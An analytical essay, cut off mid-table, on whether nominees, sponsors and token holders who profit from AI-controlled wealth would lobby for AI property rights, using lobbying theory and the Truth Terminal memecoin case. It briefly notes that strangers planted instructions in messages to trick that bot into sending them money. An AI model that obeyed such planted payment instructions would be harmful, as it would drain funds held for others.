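# Human beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth as a political lobby for AI economic rights

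## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do paid work, trade online and direct spending, but they cannot own money or other property. Only legal persons, which include humans and bodies such as companies, can do that. According to Brakel (2026) in *Should AIs be people too?*, legal persons can own property, open a bank account and sue, and they must pay taxes, keep contracts and answer for negligence. AI systems are not legal persons. Current law generally classes them with tools, products and services, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026).

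In law, a disability is a legal incapacity that applies to a whole class. A financial disability is a legal rule that stops a class of persons or things from owning property, holding accounts or making contracts in their own name. Brakel notes that married women in the Netherlands were subject to one until 1956. AI systems have this disability mostly because nobody has given them legal status. Idaho and Utah have gone further and enacted declarations that AI is not a legal person, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

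Because of this gap, repealing the restriction, or ending it entirely, would require a legislature to create a new kind of owner. Loosening is a smaller step that leaves the restriction in force but adds exceptions or permits, or weakens enforcement.

An AI system with no owner might get round this by using a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that such a system cannot set up a corporation under existing rules unless legal persons oversee it, though in theory it might form a partnership or a limited liability company (LLC) with no members. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes a version from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which someone forms an LLC, puts its operations under an AI system's control and then withdraws every human member. Others contest Bayern's claim that this works.

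### The people in between

An AI system can still decide how money moves. AI-controlled wealth is money or property whose use an AI system decides in practice, regardless of who holds the legal title. For now, the title holder must be a person or an organization run by people.

A nominee is a person or body that holds legal title to property for another who directs it or benefits from it. In Pearson's example, an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) pays a person to open a bank account on its behalf, which makes her its nominee. She might, for example, keep $200 of the $3,000 the agent earns each month. Pearson adds that she probably has little money of her own, so anyone the agent injures may find nobody worth suing. Truth Terminal, a bot whose money people hold for it, is a real case.

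According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), AI agents need a legal entity to sponsor them before they can use ordinary financial services or enter binding agreements. For example, a firm might register a company for an agent that sells translations, sign the bank's forms, answer for the business in court and keep a fifth of the profit. The translation business would then be an AI-run company, meaning a legal entity in which an AI system makes the daily decisions, whether or not a human owns it.

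Token holders own a tradable crypto token whose price depends on an agent's fame or earnings, and they may never deal with the agent itself. For example, someone might buy 10,000 tokens at 5 cents each and sell the $500 stake for $5,000 after the agent becomes famous. The buyer makes this profit despite often having no legal claim on anything the agent controls.

A beneficiary is any human who profits from AI-controlled wealth, such as a nominee, sponsor or token holder. Beneficiaries do not all want the same thing. A nominee, for example, could lose business if agents were able to open their own accounts.

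### From a restriction to a lobby

The argument is that people who benefit from AI-controlled wealth will press lawmakers for AI economic rights. These are legal powers for AI systems to own property, make contracts and sue, and they don't include the right to vote or protection from harm. The argument has six premises.

1. AI systems that cannot own property will work through people who can.
2. Those people profit from the arrangement.
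3. Loosening the restriction would raise their profit.
4. They are few, and well enough organised to lobby.
5. The public that would bear the cost is diffuse, and each member has little at stake.
6. Lawmakers respond to organised groups.

If all six hold, the restriction creates pressure for its own repeal. Repeal doesn't necessarily follow, since many lobbies campaign for decades without success.

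The argument as a whole is a conjecture. Its parts come from older work on lobbying and regulation, but nobody appears to have published the complete argument about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar idea, a feedback loop in which companies that replace people with AI use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more economic power. The loop is part of a much wider process in which human labour and judgement stop mattering to the economy, the culture and the state. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Brakel quotes, fears that legal personhood for AI would produce corporations with no humans in them that lobby politicians. In the argument about beneficiaries, humans do the lobbying, and they start before AI systems have any rights.

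Each premise can fail separately. Premises 1 and 2 are that AI systems work through people and that those people profit. Truth Terminal tests both, and the long history of land held through other people in England and Ireland tests them without AI. Premise 3, that these people would gain from looser rules, depends on how nominees, sponsors and token holders would each benefit; the men who voted for married women's property rights offer a parallel. The evidence on premise 4, which concerns organisation, is the election money of crypto and AI companies and the way US states dropped limits on companies and family trusts. Bank branching, cannabis banking, the US register of company owners and the current bills for and against AI-run companies test premises 5 and 6, that the public is diffuse and lawmakers are responsive.

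### Why a few people can outweigh many

Suppose that loosening the restriction is worth a total of $50 million a year to 5,000 beneficiaries and costs everyone else the same total. Each beneficiary gains $10,000 a year. Spread over the roughly 330 million people in the United States, the loss is about 15 cents each, and hardly anyone would write to a senator over that amount. This pattern, in which a policy's gains fall on few people in large amounts and its costs fall on many people in small ones, is usually called concentrated benefits.

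The 5,000 may still lose, because each of them has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action*. A favourable law is a collective good, which every member of the group enjoys, including those who paid nothing towards getting it. Suppose the lobbying campaign costs $2 million. A beneficiary who paid for it alone would spend $2 million to gain $10,000. One who contributes $1,000 supplies a two-thousandth of the budget, which is too little to change the result. He gets his $10,000 from a successful campaign whether or not he contributes, so he keeps the $1,000. If all 5,000 reason this way, no campaign happens, even though it would have returned $25 for every dollar in the first year.

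Olson sorted groups by how they fare on this problem. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to justify paying the whole cost alone, so somebody probably will. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who is shirking, and it may or may not organise. In a "latent" group, nobody notices shirking, and nobody pays without what Olson called selective incentives, which are separate rewards for contributors or penalties for shirkers. Larger groups are also harder to organise because more people have to communicate and bargain. Five thousand beneficiaries with equal stakes are a latent group and face the same problem as consumers or taxpayers, on a smaller scale.

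Premise 4 can still hold if the stakes are unequal. If ten large holders take half of the $50 million, each of them gains $2.5 million a year, and any one could fund the $2 million campaign alone and come out ahead. The other 4,990 free-ride, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The size of the biggest stakes is therefore a much better guide to the beneficiaries' political strength than their number.

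Olson's evidence on business lobbies fits this. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand nominal members, and about 5 per cent of them gave half its funding.

That same association often lost, though. Olson thought a small industry was strong on issues that concerned only itself, because it was usually the only organised group involved. He thought it was much weaker on issues that divided the country, where it had to take on the unions and other large organisations. Particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole could not stop progressive taxation.

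A rule that let licensed sponsors run AI companies with fewer human directors might be treated as a narrow question, but whether machines may own property probably would not. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and only 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Most of the 77% will never do more than tell a pollster so. But Brakel's article comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation with more than 35 staff. Donors can fund opposition that no individual would mount over 15 cents, so Premise 5 is weaker than the arithmetic suggests.

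### What lawmakers give, and where they stop

Olson's theory is about who organises. The Chicago economist George Stigler took up the question of why politicians should oblige them in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry buys. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can offer campaign money, party workers and its members' votes. A voter who stands to lose a few cents has no reason to find out what happened. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit.

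Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that every US state imposed on trucks in the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had an interest in tight limits. He compared the 48 states and found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks competed less) and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, those factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. In a second test, he expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first in a list of the article's five core weaknesses.

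Some of Stigler's work counts against a lobby for AI economic rights. He thought the smallest industries were shut out of politics unless they had some special advantage, such as being clustered in a thinly populated district. He also thought any industry with enough political power would use it to keep newcomers out, because it would otherwise have to share its gains with them. Full repeal would let newcomers in. Established sponsors might gain more from a permit that only they could hold, and Stigler's reasoning implies that they would ask for one.

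Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's account into a formal model and found limits that Stigler had mentioned only in passing. A politician in the model wants the largest possible majority, *M*, and chooses how many people to favour and how much to give them:

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Here *n* is the number of people who benefit and *N* is the number of all potential voters. *f* is the probability that a beneficiary lends support, and *h* is the probability that someone who pays for the benefit opposes it, both net of any votes that go the other way. A larger transfer raises *f* because each beneficiary gets more, but it also requires a heavier tax, which raises *h*. The politician increases the transfer until one more dollar would lose as much support as it wins.

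The politician reaches that point before the tax brings in as much as it could, so even a lobby that wins outright gets less than it wants. The last increases needed to reach the maximum would bring in almost no extra money but would still make enemies.

With the figures from the example, 5,000 beneficiaries can add at most 5,000 votes to the majority, and 5,001 new opponents anywhere in the country would outweigh them. On votes alone, favoring the beneficiaries is a poor choice for the politician, so the lobby's money has to make up the difference. In Peltzman's model, money reduces opposition by funding campaigns and persuasion. He also showed that a politician gains by treating members of the same group differently, so some producers may pay even where most benefit. For AI, this might mean permits for some sponsors and new charges on others.

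Gary Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, took account of deadweight cost, the value lost when people change what they do to avoid a tax or collect a subsidy. Becker argued that as this cost rises, subsidized groups exert less political pressure and taxpayers exert more.

The $50 million example assumed no waste. If AI ownership led to frauds for which nobody could be sued, the public might lose $200 million for beneficiaries to gain $50 million, and resistance should grow. If AI systems with contract and property rights would trade with people to the benefit of both, as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the lobby would meet much less resistance. Its prospects therefore depend partly on the merits of its case, which simpler accounts of lobbying leave out.

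This body of theory has an awkward record of prediction. Theodore Keeler (1984), in *Theories of regulation and the deregulation movement*, observed that American lawmakers began reforming many industries in the public interest just after economists had come to believe that regulation served special interests. Keeler extended Peltzman's theory to explain both the previous fifty years of regulation and the reforms. The extension may be right, but a theory that fits both keeping a restriction and removing it can't be used to predict whether restrictions on AI systems will be kept or removed.

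### Laws that create their own lobbies

Olson, Stigler, Peltzman and Becker mostly start from groups that already have an interest to defend. The argument about AI also needs the idea that a law can create such a group. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and the best-known statement of it is Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause*. Laws give people resources and incentives and shape what they know and expect, so policies help produce the groups that later defend or attack them.

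Olson's book contains a good example, though he wrote long before the term was common. American farmers kept founding organisations that collapsed within a few years. Then, under the Smith-Lever Act of 1914, the federal government began sharing with the states the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only in counties where farmers had formed an association, which came to be called a Farm Bureau. The agent often had to keep the local bureau going or lose his job. The bureaus combined into state bodies and then into a national one, which became the largest farm organisation in the country. Public money had covered the cost of organising, which farmers had been unable to sustain on their own.

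A rule against AI ownership could work in a similar way, by creating paid work for the people who hold the money. It is much less certain whether those people would oppose the rule or defend it. A Farm Bureau had good reason to defend the spending that sustained it, and a nominee who earns a fee because agents cannot open accounts has much the same reason to defend the rule. The rule would undermine itself only if its beneficiaries wanted something it denies them, such as contracts that a court will enforce or, for token holders, a legal claim on the agent's assets. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, that loosening the rule would raise their profit.

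AI companies are a richer group that also stands to gain from leaving things as they are, because they own the AI systems they create and keep what the systems earn. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares this with slavery and serfdom, which often lasted a long time even though they did great harm to society, because the harm was spread widely while the profits went to a concentrated interest group. If the comparison holds, AI companies have the small numbers and large stakes that the beneficiaries have under premise 4, and a reason to use these advantages against AI economic rights.

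## Truth Terminal, a bot whose money people hold for it

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. Fans and speculators have sent it crypto tokens once worth tens of millions of dollars on paper, and people hold them on its behalf because it can't own anything. This is probably the best-known such arrangement, and it tests whether AI systems work through people (premise 1) and whether those people profit (premise 2).

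### How the bot came to have money

Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, built the bot out of an earlier experiment. In March 2024, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, he set two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talking to each other with no human taking part. Over more than 9,000 conversations, they came up with a joke religion based on Goatse, an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey then wanted a model that imitated him, so that it could keep Claude talking indefinitely. He trained one on his own chats but made a coding mistake. According to Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, most of the training data ended up being moments when Ayrey had said something that made Claude refuse. The clone was crude, attention-seeking and preoccupied with the religion. It was a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download and retrain,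 and it began posting on 17 June 2024, according to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an early follower, haggled with the bot in public and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin on 8 or 9 July, according to Blockworks' timeline. The bot had told him it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen called the payment a grant with no strings attached. Helm, who covered the story for The Information, described it as an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project, which would be more ordinary than a gift to a machine.

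The bot had also pitched Andreessen a token of its own, which only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users started courting the bot in the hope of qualifying. On 10 October 2024, before any such token launched, an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a different new token, Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. It was a memecoin, which has no business behind it and which people buy because a joke is popular and may spread further. Ayrey has said that he asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, got a yes each time and approved a post endorsing it.

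Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot created GOAT. Two weeks after the launch, the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) that nobody knew who had, though Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar. Lazar also described how the price plunged when someone took a spelling error as proof that a human was writing the posts. The price later recovered. GOAT's total value passed $300 million within six days of the launch and peaked at about $1.3 billion.

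Thousands of imitators made memecoins in the bot's honour, pestered it about them on X and sent some to its wallet, hoping that a mention would raise the price. This worked for Fartcoin, which had a market value of $2.4 billion by January 2025. Unknown traders had found the name in one of the bot's published conversations, where it was a favourite among several ideas for raising money.

### What the wallets were worth

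Published estimates of the bot's wealth range from under $1 million to over $66 million within a few months. Prices moved a great deal over that time, and the estimates count different things. For an early estimate, *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), the crypto data firm Arkham added up everything in a single wallet. Three months later the bot had a new treasury of hundreds of tokens, which Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, valued at $43 million. The highest figure is a peak that the BBC published using data from the service Dune.

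| Date | Value | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | about $656,000 | One wallet, including $635,000 of GOAT | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | about $1 million | 1.93 million GOAT at 52 cents each, and nothing else | Lazar |
| Late January 2025 | $43 million | More than 500 kinds of donated token | Vasileva |
| Early 2025 | over $66 million | All crypto holdings at their peak | Solana Compass |

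People sometimes overstated the bot's wealth by mistake. In October 2024 the Daily Dot summarised a viral post as claiming that the AI was essentially worth $150 million, but that was the value of all the GOAT in existence, and the bot had about 0.2% of it.

Even the correct figures are paper values, calculated by multiplying the latest price by the number of tokens. They overstate what a sale would raise, because selling all the tokens would lower the price. More than $25 million of the $43 million was in one donated token, BORI, and another $7.4 million was in Fartcoin. Vasileva judged that the treasury could not readily sell the donated tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them.

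One large sale did go through on 21 January 2025, when an anonymous buyer bought 15 million Fartcoin in a private deal and agreed not to resell them in a way that disturbed the market. At the public price two days later, the tokens would have been worth about $22 million, but a buyer who accepts such a condition normally expects a discount. The money available to spend was therefore probably in the millions or low tens of millions of dollars, still enough to pay several times over for the $2 million lobbying campaign in the earlier example. The holdings have lost much of their value since the peak, according to Solana Compass.

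### Who could move the money

The bot has never held its wallet keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. In an October 2024 disclosure, translated by the crypto news site ChainCatcher, Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet himself and would move it to a trust or something similar. He said he would leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions. Strangers were already trying to trick the bot into sending them money by planting instructions in messages to it. Lazar thought this was pointless, because the bot could act only through Ayrey.

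TechCrunch reported in December 2024, according to Solana Compass' summary, that Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council had to approve any movement of the funds. The following month he described the council as a group of highly ethical humans who would act as the bot's agents and advocates and as a source of training data, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus*. A finance committee also discussed the treasury with Ayrey in early January, and those talks led to the Fartcoin sale.

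In the same announcement, Ayrey said he had set up a foundation, the Truth Collective, to hold the wallets and the intellectual property. He compared it to a guardianship or conservatorship, in which one person manages the affairs of someone legally considered unable to do so. He called it a short-term solution. The long-term aim was to make the bot an autonomous entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*.

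It is unclear how far this has got. Reports from January 2025 treat the foundation as established, but in October 2025 the BBC described the Truth Collective as a planned non-profit that would own the bot's assets until the law lets an AI own things. According to Solana Compass, the project's own wiki still lists the "legal container" as in progress, with legal personhood as a long-term goal. Either the foundation exists and the transfer is unfinished, or the early reports called it established before it was. In the second case, Ayrey may still legally own at least some of the tokens.

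Tax gave Ayrey a reason to want the ownership of the assets settled. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign them to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill on their paper value. That concern suggests a tax office was unlikely to accept that the tokens belonged to a bot. Ayrey presents himself as something like the bot's nominee, but a nominee normally acts for someone the law recognises. Here the law recognises only Ayrey, or the foundation once it holds title.

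It's also doubtful whether this counts as AI-controlled wealth. Ayrey consults the bot, but he approves every post. If a draft looks harmful, he asks the model for alternatives and picks the one that seems closest to its apparent preference. He described the process to Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, as selecting branches and finding his way to the novel ones. Ayrey and a committee of people decided to sell the Fartcoin. Although the bot's posts attracted the money, people decide what happens to it. Truth Terminal therefore supports Premise 1 less than its fame as the first AI millionaire would suggest. An agent that chose its own payments and needed a human only for a signature would be a much better test.

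### Why Ayrey wants legal rights for the bot

Ayrey has said he wants the foundation to protect the bot from outside interference and loss of sovereignty, and to provide it with legal help and developers. He also told Pirate Wires that treating the bot with dignity was the right thing to do. Personal profit is not among the reasons he has given.

Ayrey's more unusual reason is to influence future AI systems. Language models learn from what people have published, so he thinks stories about humans and AI systems treating each other well will make later models better behaved. He calls this "culture bombing the future". On this view, the foundation would be worth having partly because people will write about it, whatever it does for Truth Terminal.

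It is unclear how literally to take all this. Pirate Wires, which is sympathetic, says only that Ayrey is "at least committed to the bit" of treating the bot as sovereign. In the interview that Agnew published in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey was wary of the idea that chatbots are people. He said that they simulate people well, and that there was a deep risk of users feeling that the simulations had a soul. The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer went further, telling the BBC that today's models have no desires when nobody is prompting them.

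Someone can hold these views and still want the foundation, because a legal structure can protect a project and set an example even if nobody thinks the bot minds being poor. But these views make it harder to argue that current law wrongs the bot, which a legislator would probably ask about first.

### Who has money at stake

In October 2024 Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all of it gifts. He had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and he had not traded since the price surged. He wrote that he certainly hoped to benefit from the token, but that trading on what he knew about the bot would go against his integrity. The holding was worth more than $800,000 when Lazar wrote about it. Three months later it was worth about $395,000, and Ayrey promised to donate it to the bot once that was practical.

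If he keeps the promise, he will have no GOAT left to profit from, but he will still have other interests. Two venture firms and a private backer fund his research lab, Upward Spiral, which runs the bot and gets much of its reputation from it. The bot has repeatedly offered him all its memecoin money, and he hopes that it will one day choose to become an investor and sit on his board. If the bot had property rights, it could then finance the company of the person who shaped its preferences. This doesn't show that he wants the rights for the money, but he would have a personal stake in any campaign he ran for AI ownership.

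Ayrey is, loosely speaking, the most political of the people involved. He argues publicly for the bot's independence, and the project's roadmap includes legal personhood. This is advocacy by example, and it falls short of asking legislators to change the law.

**The foundation.** On paper, the Truth Collective looks like a body that could start a lobby. Its council is small, so free-riding would be easy to spot, and the foundation is meant to last until the law changes, which gives it a standing reason to want that change. It may also have the money for a campaign. Ayrey said in January 2025 that it had the capital to hire a team, make grants and buy equipment such as processors for running AI models. Some of the Fartcoin money was spent on more GOAT, which the foundation intends to hold for the long term. Ayrey planned a sustainable council structure and infrastructure for the bot's self-improvement,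 but his plans did not include lobbying.

People who sent tokens to the bot wanted publicity and competed with each other for its posts. Blockworks described streams of entrepreneurs and influencers trying to nudge the bot towards their own projects. Whether they succeeded depended on Ayrey's approval, not on property law. When he built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts, he hurt their prospects more than any statute had. They seem an unlikely constituency for AI economic rights, because the existing rules already allowed the endorsements they wanted, and most of them probably lost interest when none came.

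Anyone who bought GOAT early and sold near the top made a large profit from an AI system's posts. Ayrey complained to Agnew that a lot of people were making a lot of money off the output of "what is basically — a baby". So premise 2 holds for some buyers. It fails for those on the other side of these trades who lost money, because they didn't benefit from the token. Someone who bought at 85 cents in October 2024 and held until late January had lost more than 60% of the money.

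The buyers have no legal claim on the bot or its wallet, and GOAT produces no income, so they can profit only by selling it for more than they paid. Lazar's anecdote about the spelling error suggests that the price depends partly on people believing that the bot is a real and fairly independent AI, and formal legal status might strengthen that belief. But the announcements that visibly moved the price came from Ayrey, so holders who want to influence it have more reason to lobby him than legislators. GOAT rose about 16% in a day when he revealed that the treasury had been buying it and that he would give his own tokens away.

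Olson's theory predicts that the holders with the largest stakes are the most likely to lobby. By Vasileva's figures, the bigger holders of Fartcoin had unrealised gains of between $5.3 million and $37 million in January 2025. Any of them could have paid for a $2 million campaign, but they would have needed some reason to think that a law on AI ownership would raise the price of Fartcoin enough to cover the cost, and there isn't an obvious one.

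Solana Compass, Pirate Wires, Lazar and the crypto news sites report no lobbying, campaign donation or draft bill from Ayrey, the foundation, the donors or the token buyers. This is weak evidence that there was none. Most of these accounts date from 2024 and early 2025 and cover token prices and internet culture, so they could easily have missed a quiet approach to a legislator. They are less likely to have missed a public campaign by GOAT holders for the bot's right to own property, which would have been very newsworthy. Andreessen, whose industry spends heavily on American elections, has said he had no part in creating GOAT, owns none and has no financial interest in it.

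### Other agents with tokens

Lazar reports that somebody had launched a coin named after another AI account, Fi, before Truth Terminal had one, but it was unsuccessful. An exchange between Fi and Truth Terminal led a user to ask for Truth Terminal's wallet address. People have since launched many more agents with tokens through services such as Virtuals and ElizaOS.

The rights of someone who holds such a token depend on its terms. Strangers created GOAT without any agreement with Ayrey, and it gives its holders no rights. If an issuer promised holders a share of an agent's earnings, the token would be closer to company stock, and its holders would have a much more direct interest in whether the agent could sign contracts and collect debts. Both kinds of token can have similar price charts, so the price is little help in judging whether holders have anything to lobby for.

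Holders in either position depend on whoever controls the agent's wallet. Vasileva points out that humans control the wallets of all AI agents and can sell any tokens sent there for exposure. Impostors are another danger. On 29 October 2024, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and promoted a fake token named after his Claude experiment. They made about $600,000 before the price collapsed, according to Solana Compass. The attackers did not touch the bot's own account or wallets, and buyers of the fake token had no claim on them.

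Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not anticipate software making financial transactions without human involvement, and that policy is still adapting. Vasileva suggested that other agents might copy Truth Terminal's legal structure to protect their crypto holdings. If they do, there will be more councils like Ayrey's, each with a treasury to look after and a founding purpose that refers to a change in the law.

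## What nominees, sponsors and token holders would gain from repeal

The argument depends on there being beneficiaries who would make more money if AI systems could own property, but most nominees would make less, because agents with their own accounts would stop paying them. The effect on token holders is less clear, because repeal would increase the wealth an agent could share with them but reduce its need to do so.

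### An agent with $100 million

Suppose an agent controls $100 million, which earns $10 million a year. (All figures here are invented.) A nominee holds the money and charges $2 million a year. Another $3 million is lost to theft, frozen accounts and unenforceable contracts. Some such losses are likely because, as Pearson points out, wealth held outside the legal system cannot be used to buy property or enforce contracts, or be left safely with an intermediary. Token holders get half of the remaining $5 million, and the agent keeps the other half.

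If the legislature repeals the disability, the agent drops the nominee and spends $0.2 million on accountants, registration and other compliance. Its losses fall to $0.5 million, because it can use an ordinary bank and sue people who cheat it. That leaves $9.3 million. If the holders still get half, their income rises from $2.5 million to $4.65 million, a gain of $2.15 million. The nominee loses the whole $2 million.

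Together, the humans in the arrangement are only $150,000 a year better off, while the agent gains $2.15 million. This is a problem for an argument that relies on the humans to do the lobbying.

The holders' gain also depends on keeping their half. They need about 27% of the $9.3 million to match their old income. At 20%, they would get $1.86 million and be worse off.

Their share might well fall that far. An agent that can borrow from a bank or issue shares has less use for token holders, and Pearson asks why agents should let human owners of Bitcoin profit from AI transactions when the agents could mint their own currency. The agent can't commit in advance to protecting that share, because it can't make a binding contract before repeal. The nominee can sign one, but loses control of the money at repeal. Careful token holders would therefore want the repealing law to make the agent's earlier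 promises binding, and they would have to lobby for that clause too.

### When the holders' answer changes

The holders gain from repeal if

*s*₁ / *s*₀ > (*E* − *F* − *L*₀) / (*E* − *C* − *L*₁)

*s*₀ and *s*₁ are the holders' shares before and after repeal, *E* is the agent's earnings, *F* is the nominee's fee, *C* is the cost of compliance, and *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the losses before and after repeal. In the example the right-hand side is 5 / 9.3, or about 0.54, so the holders can give up nearly half their share and still break even.

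That margin shrinks if nominees get better at their job. Suppose competition pushes the fee down to $0.5 million and safer custody cuts the losses to $1 million. The holders then receive $4.25 million under the disability. Repeal would add at most $0.4 million, and they would lose from it if their share fell below about 46%. If theft and bad contracts instead cost $7 million a year, the holders would get only $0.5 million under the disability and would gain from repeal even with a 6% share. Demand for repeal should be strongest where the workarounds are worst and weaken as they improve.

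Some nominees will own tokens too. On the original figures, a nominee would need to own 93% of the tokens for the gain on them to cover the lost fee. With a fee of $0.5 million and everything else unchanged, 36% would be enough. A nominee paid mainly in tokens might therefore support repeal, but one paid mainly in fees almost certainly wouldn't.

None of this applies to Truth Terminal's memecoin, GOAT, which pays its holders nothing under either rule.

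If tokens carry a share of earnings, their price should rise as soon as repeal looks likely. If buyers want a 10% return, a claim to $2.5 million a year is worth $25 million, and a claim to $4.65 million a year is worth $46.5 million. Dorf on Law's *Pulling the Rug Out From Under People Is Unfair* (2015) describes the same effect with rent control. Landlords who bought controlled buildings paid less because of the controls, so they gain a windfall from repeal.

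The essay adds that rational buyers would price in the chance of repeal. If they thought repeal had an even chance, the tokens would already cost about $35.75 million, and early holders could sell and take half of the gain without any law passing. Because that gain depends on other people expecting repeal, early holders have more reason to promote the idea loudly than to pay for years of lobbying.

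### The transitional gains trap

The nominee's position also has a price. If the $2 million fee cost nothing to earn, a buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay $20 million for the business. The founder would leave with the profit, and the new owner would earn an ordinary return but lose all $20 million if the legislature repealed the disability.

The economist Gordon Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, explained why many government programmes are hard to end. A programme enriches the people who are in the industry when it starts. The price of entry then rises until it absorbs the whole gain, so people who enter later do no better than they would elsewhere. They would still lose a great deal if the programme ended. People therefore fight to keep privileges that earn them no more than the normal competitive return, as Carden and Moore (2025) put it in *The transitional gains trap*.

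Tullock's main example, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*, was the taxi medallion, a permit to operate a cab. The Manhattan Institute reports that the price of a New York medallion rose by more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013, and that one sold for $1.26 million. The buyer paid upfront for the extra income expected from a continued shortage of cabs.

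Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, thought New York could no longer deregulate, because deregulation would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their cabs. Phasing out the permits would not help much, since few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. He described a scheme in Dublin that gave established operators new licences to sell to newcomers, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Kay called the harm from such systems irreversible. About ten years later, Uber and similar services had brought the medallion market close to collapse, according to Living Economics, and lenders foreclosed on many owners. New technology had undermined a permit system that reformers could not remove, and agents that keep their money in crypto wallets and never need a bank account could undermine nominees in the same way.

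A more basic doubt about applying Tullock to nominees is that nobody needs a medallion to hold money for an AI system. If anyone can enter the business, fees should fall to roughly what the work and the legal risk cost, and a nominee with costs of $1.9 million would lose only $100,000 a year from repeal. The trap requires something that keeps competitors out, such as a licence, which a legislature might well require from sponsors to protect the public. Investors could then buy licensed firms at prices based on the restriction lasting, which would give them a strong reason to resist its repeal.

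In that case the nominee firm would have $20 million at stake, about as much as the token holders' $21.5 million if they kept their half. But the nominee is a single firm and there may be thousands of token holders, so under Olson's theory the nominee would have the advantage.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that profits from a restriction rarely has to defend it alone. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to make the rules cheaper, but some were afraid he would succeed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists'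 moral argument provides the public justification for a law that both groups want.

Nominees could oppose repeal because, like bootleggers under Prohibition, they profit from the ban. They could defend it without mentioning their fees by arguing that AI should remain a tool under human control, as advocacy groups and a large majority of the public already say. Lawyers and compliance firms might join them. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, observed that officials who run complicated schemes tend to oppose simple ones because their salaries depend on the complexity.

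Token holders could find their own Baptists among people who think AI systems deserve rights, or that contracts would make them safer to deal with. Yandle's theory does little to predict which coalition would win. The 1983 version leaves out voters, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out, and voters have clear opinions on AI personhood. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who had worked in several administrations, found that the moral arguments that prevail can differ greatly between administrations. A government that cared mostly about innovation might listen to people its predecessor had ignored.

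Bootleggers can also change sides. Yandle gives the example of AT&T, whose telephone monopoly depended on regulation. The company became less interested in keeping that protection when microwave, satellite and computer technology opened up a field that promised more profit but that the rules kept it from entering. Nominees might likewise turn against the restriction if it stopped them from earning more by owning AI-run companies than they earn by signing forms for agents.

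### Keeping a human owner

Many beneficiaries would gain more from a partial loosening of the law than from full repeal. The law could still require a human owner but let a sponsor put the agent's business into a company with a liability shield. People the agent harms could then claim the company's assets but not the sponsor's house or savings. Lawmakers in Delaware have considered a version with a single human member.

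The sponsor might accept a fee of $1.5 million because the personal risk is lower. A company can sue and use a bank, so losses might fall to $1 million, slightly more than under full repeal.

| $ million a year | Disability | Loosening | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fee to nominee or sponsor | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Theft, freezes and bad contracts | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
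| Left to share | 5 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
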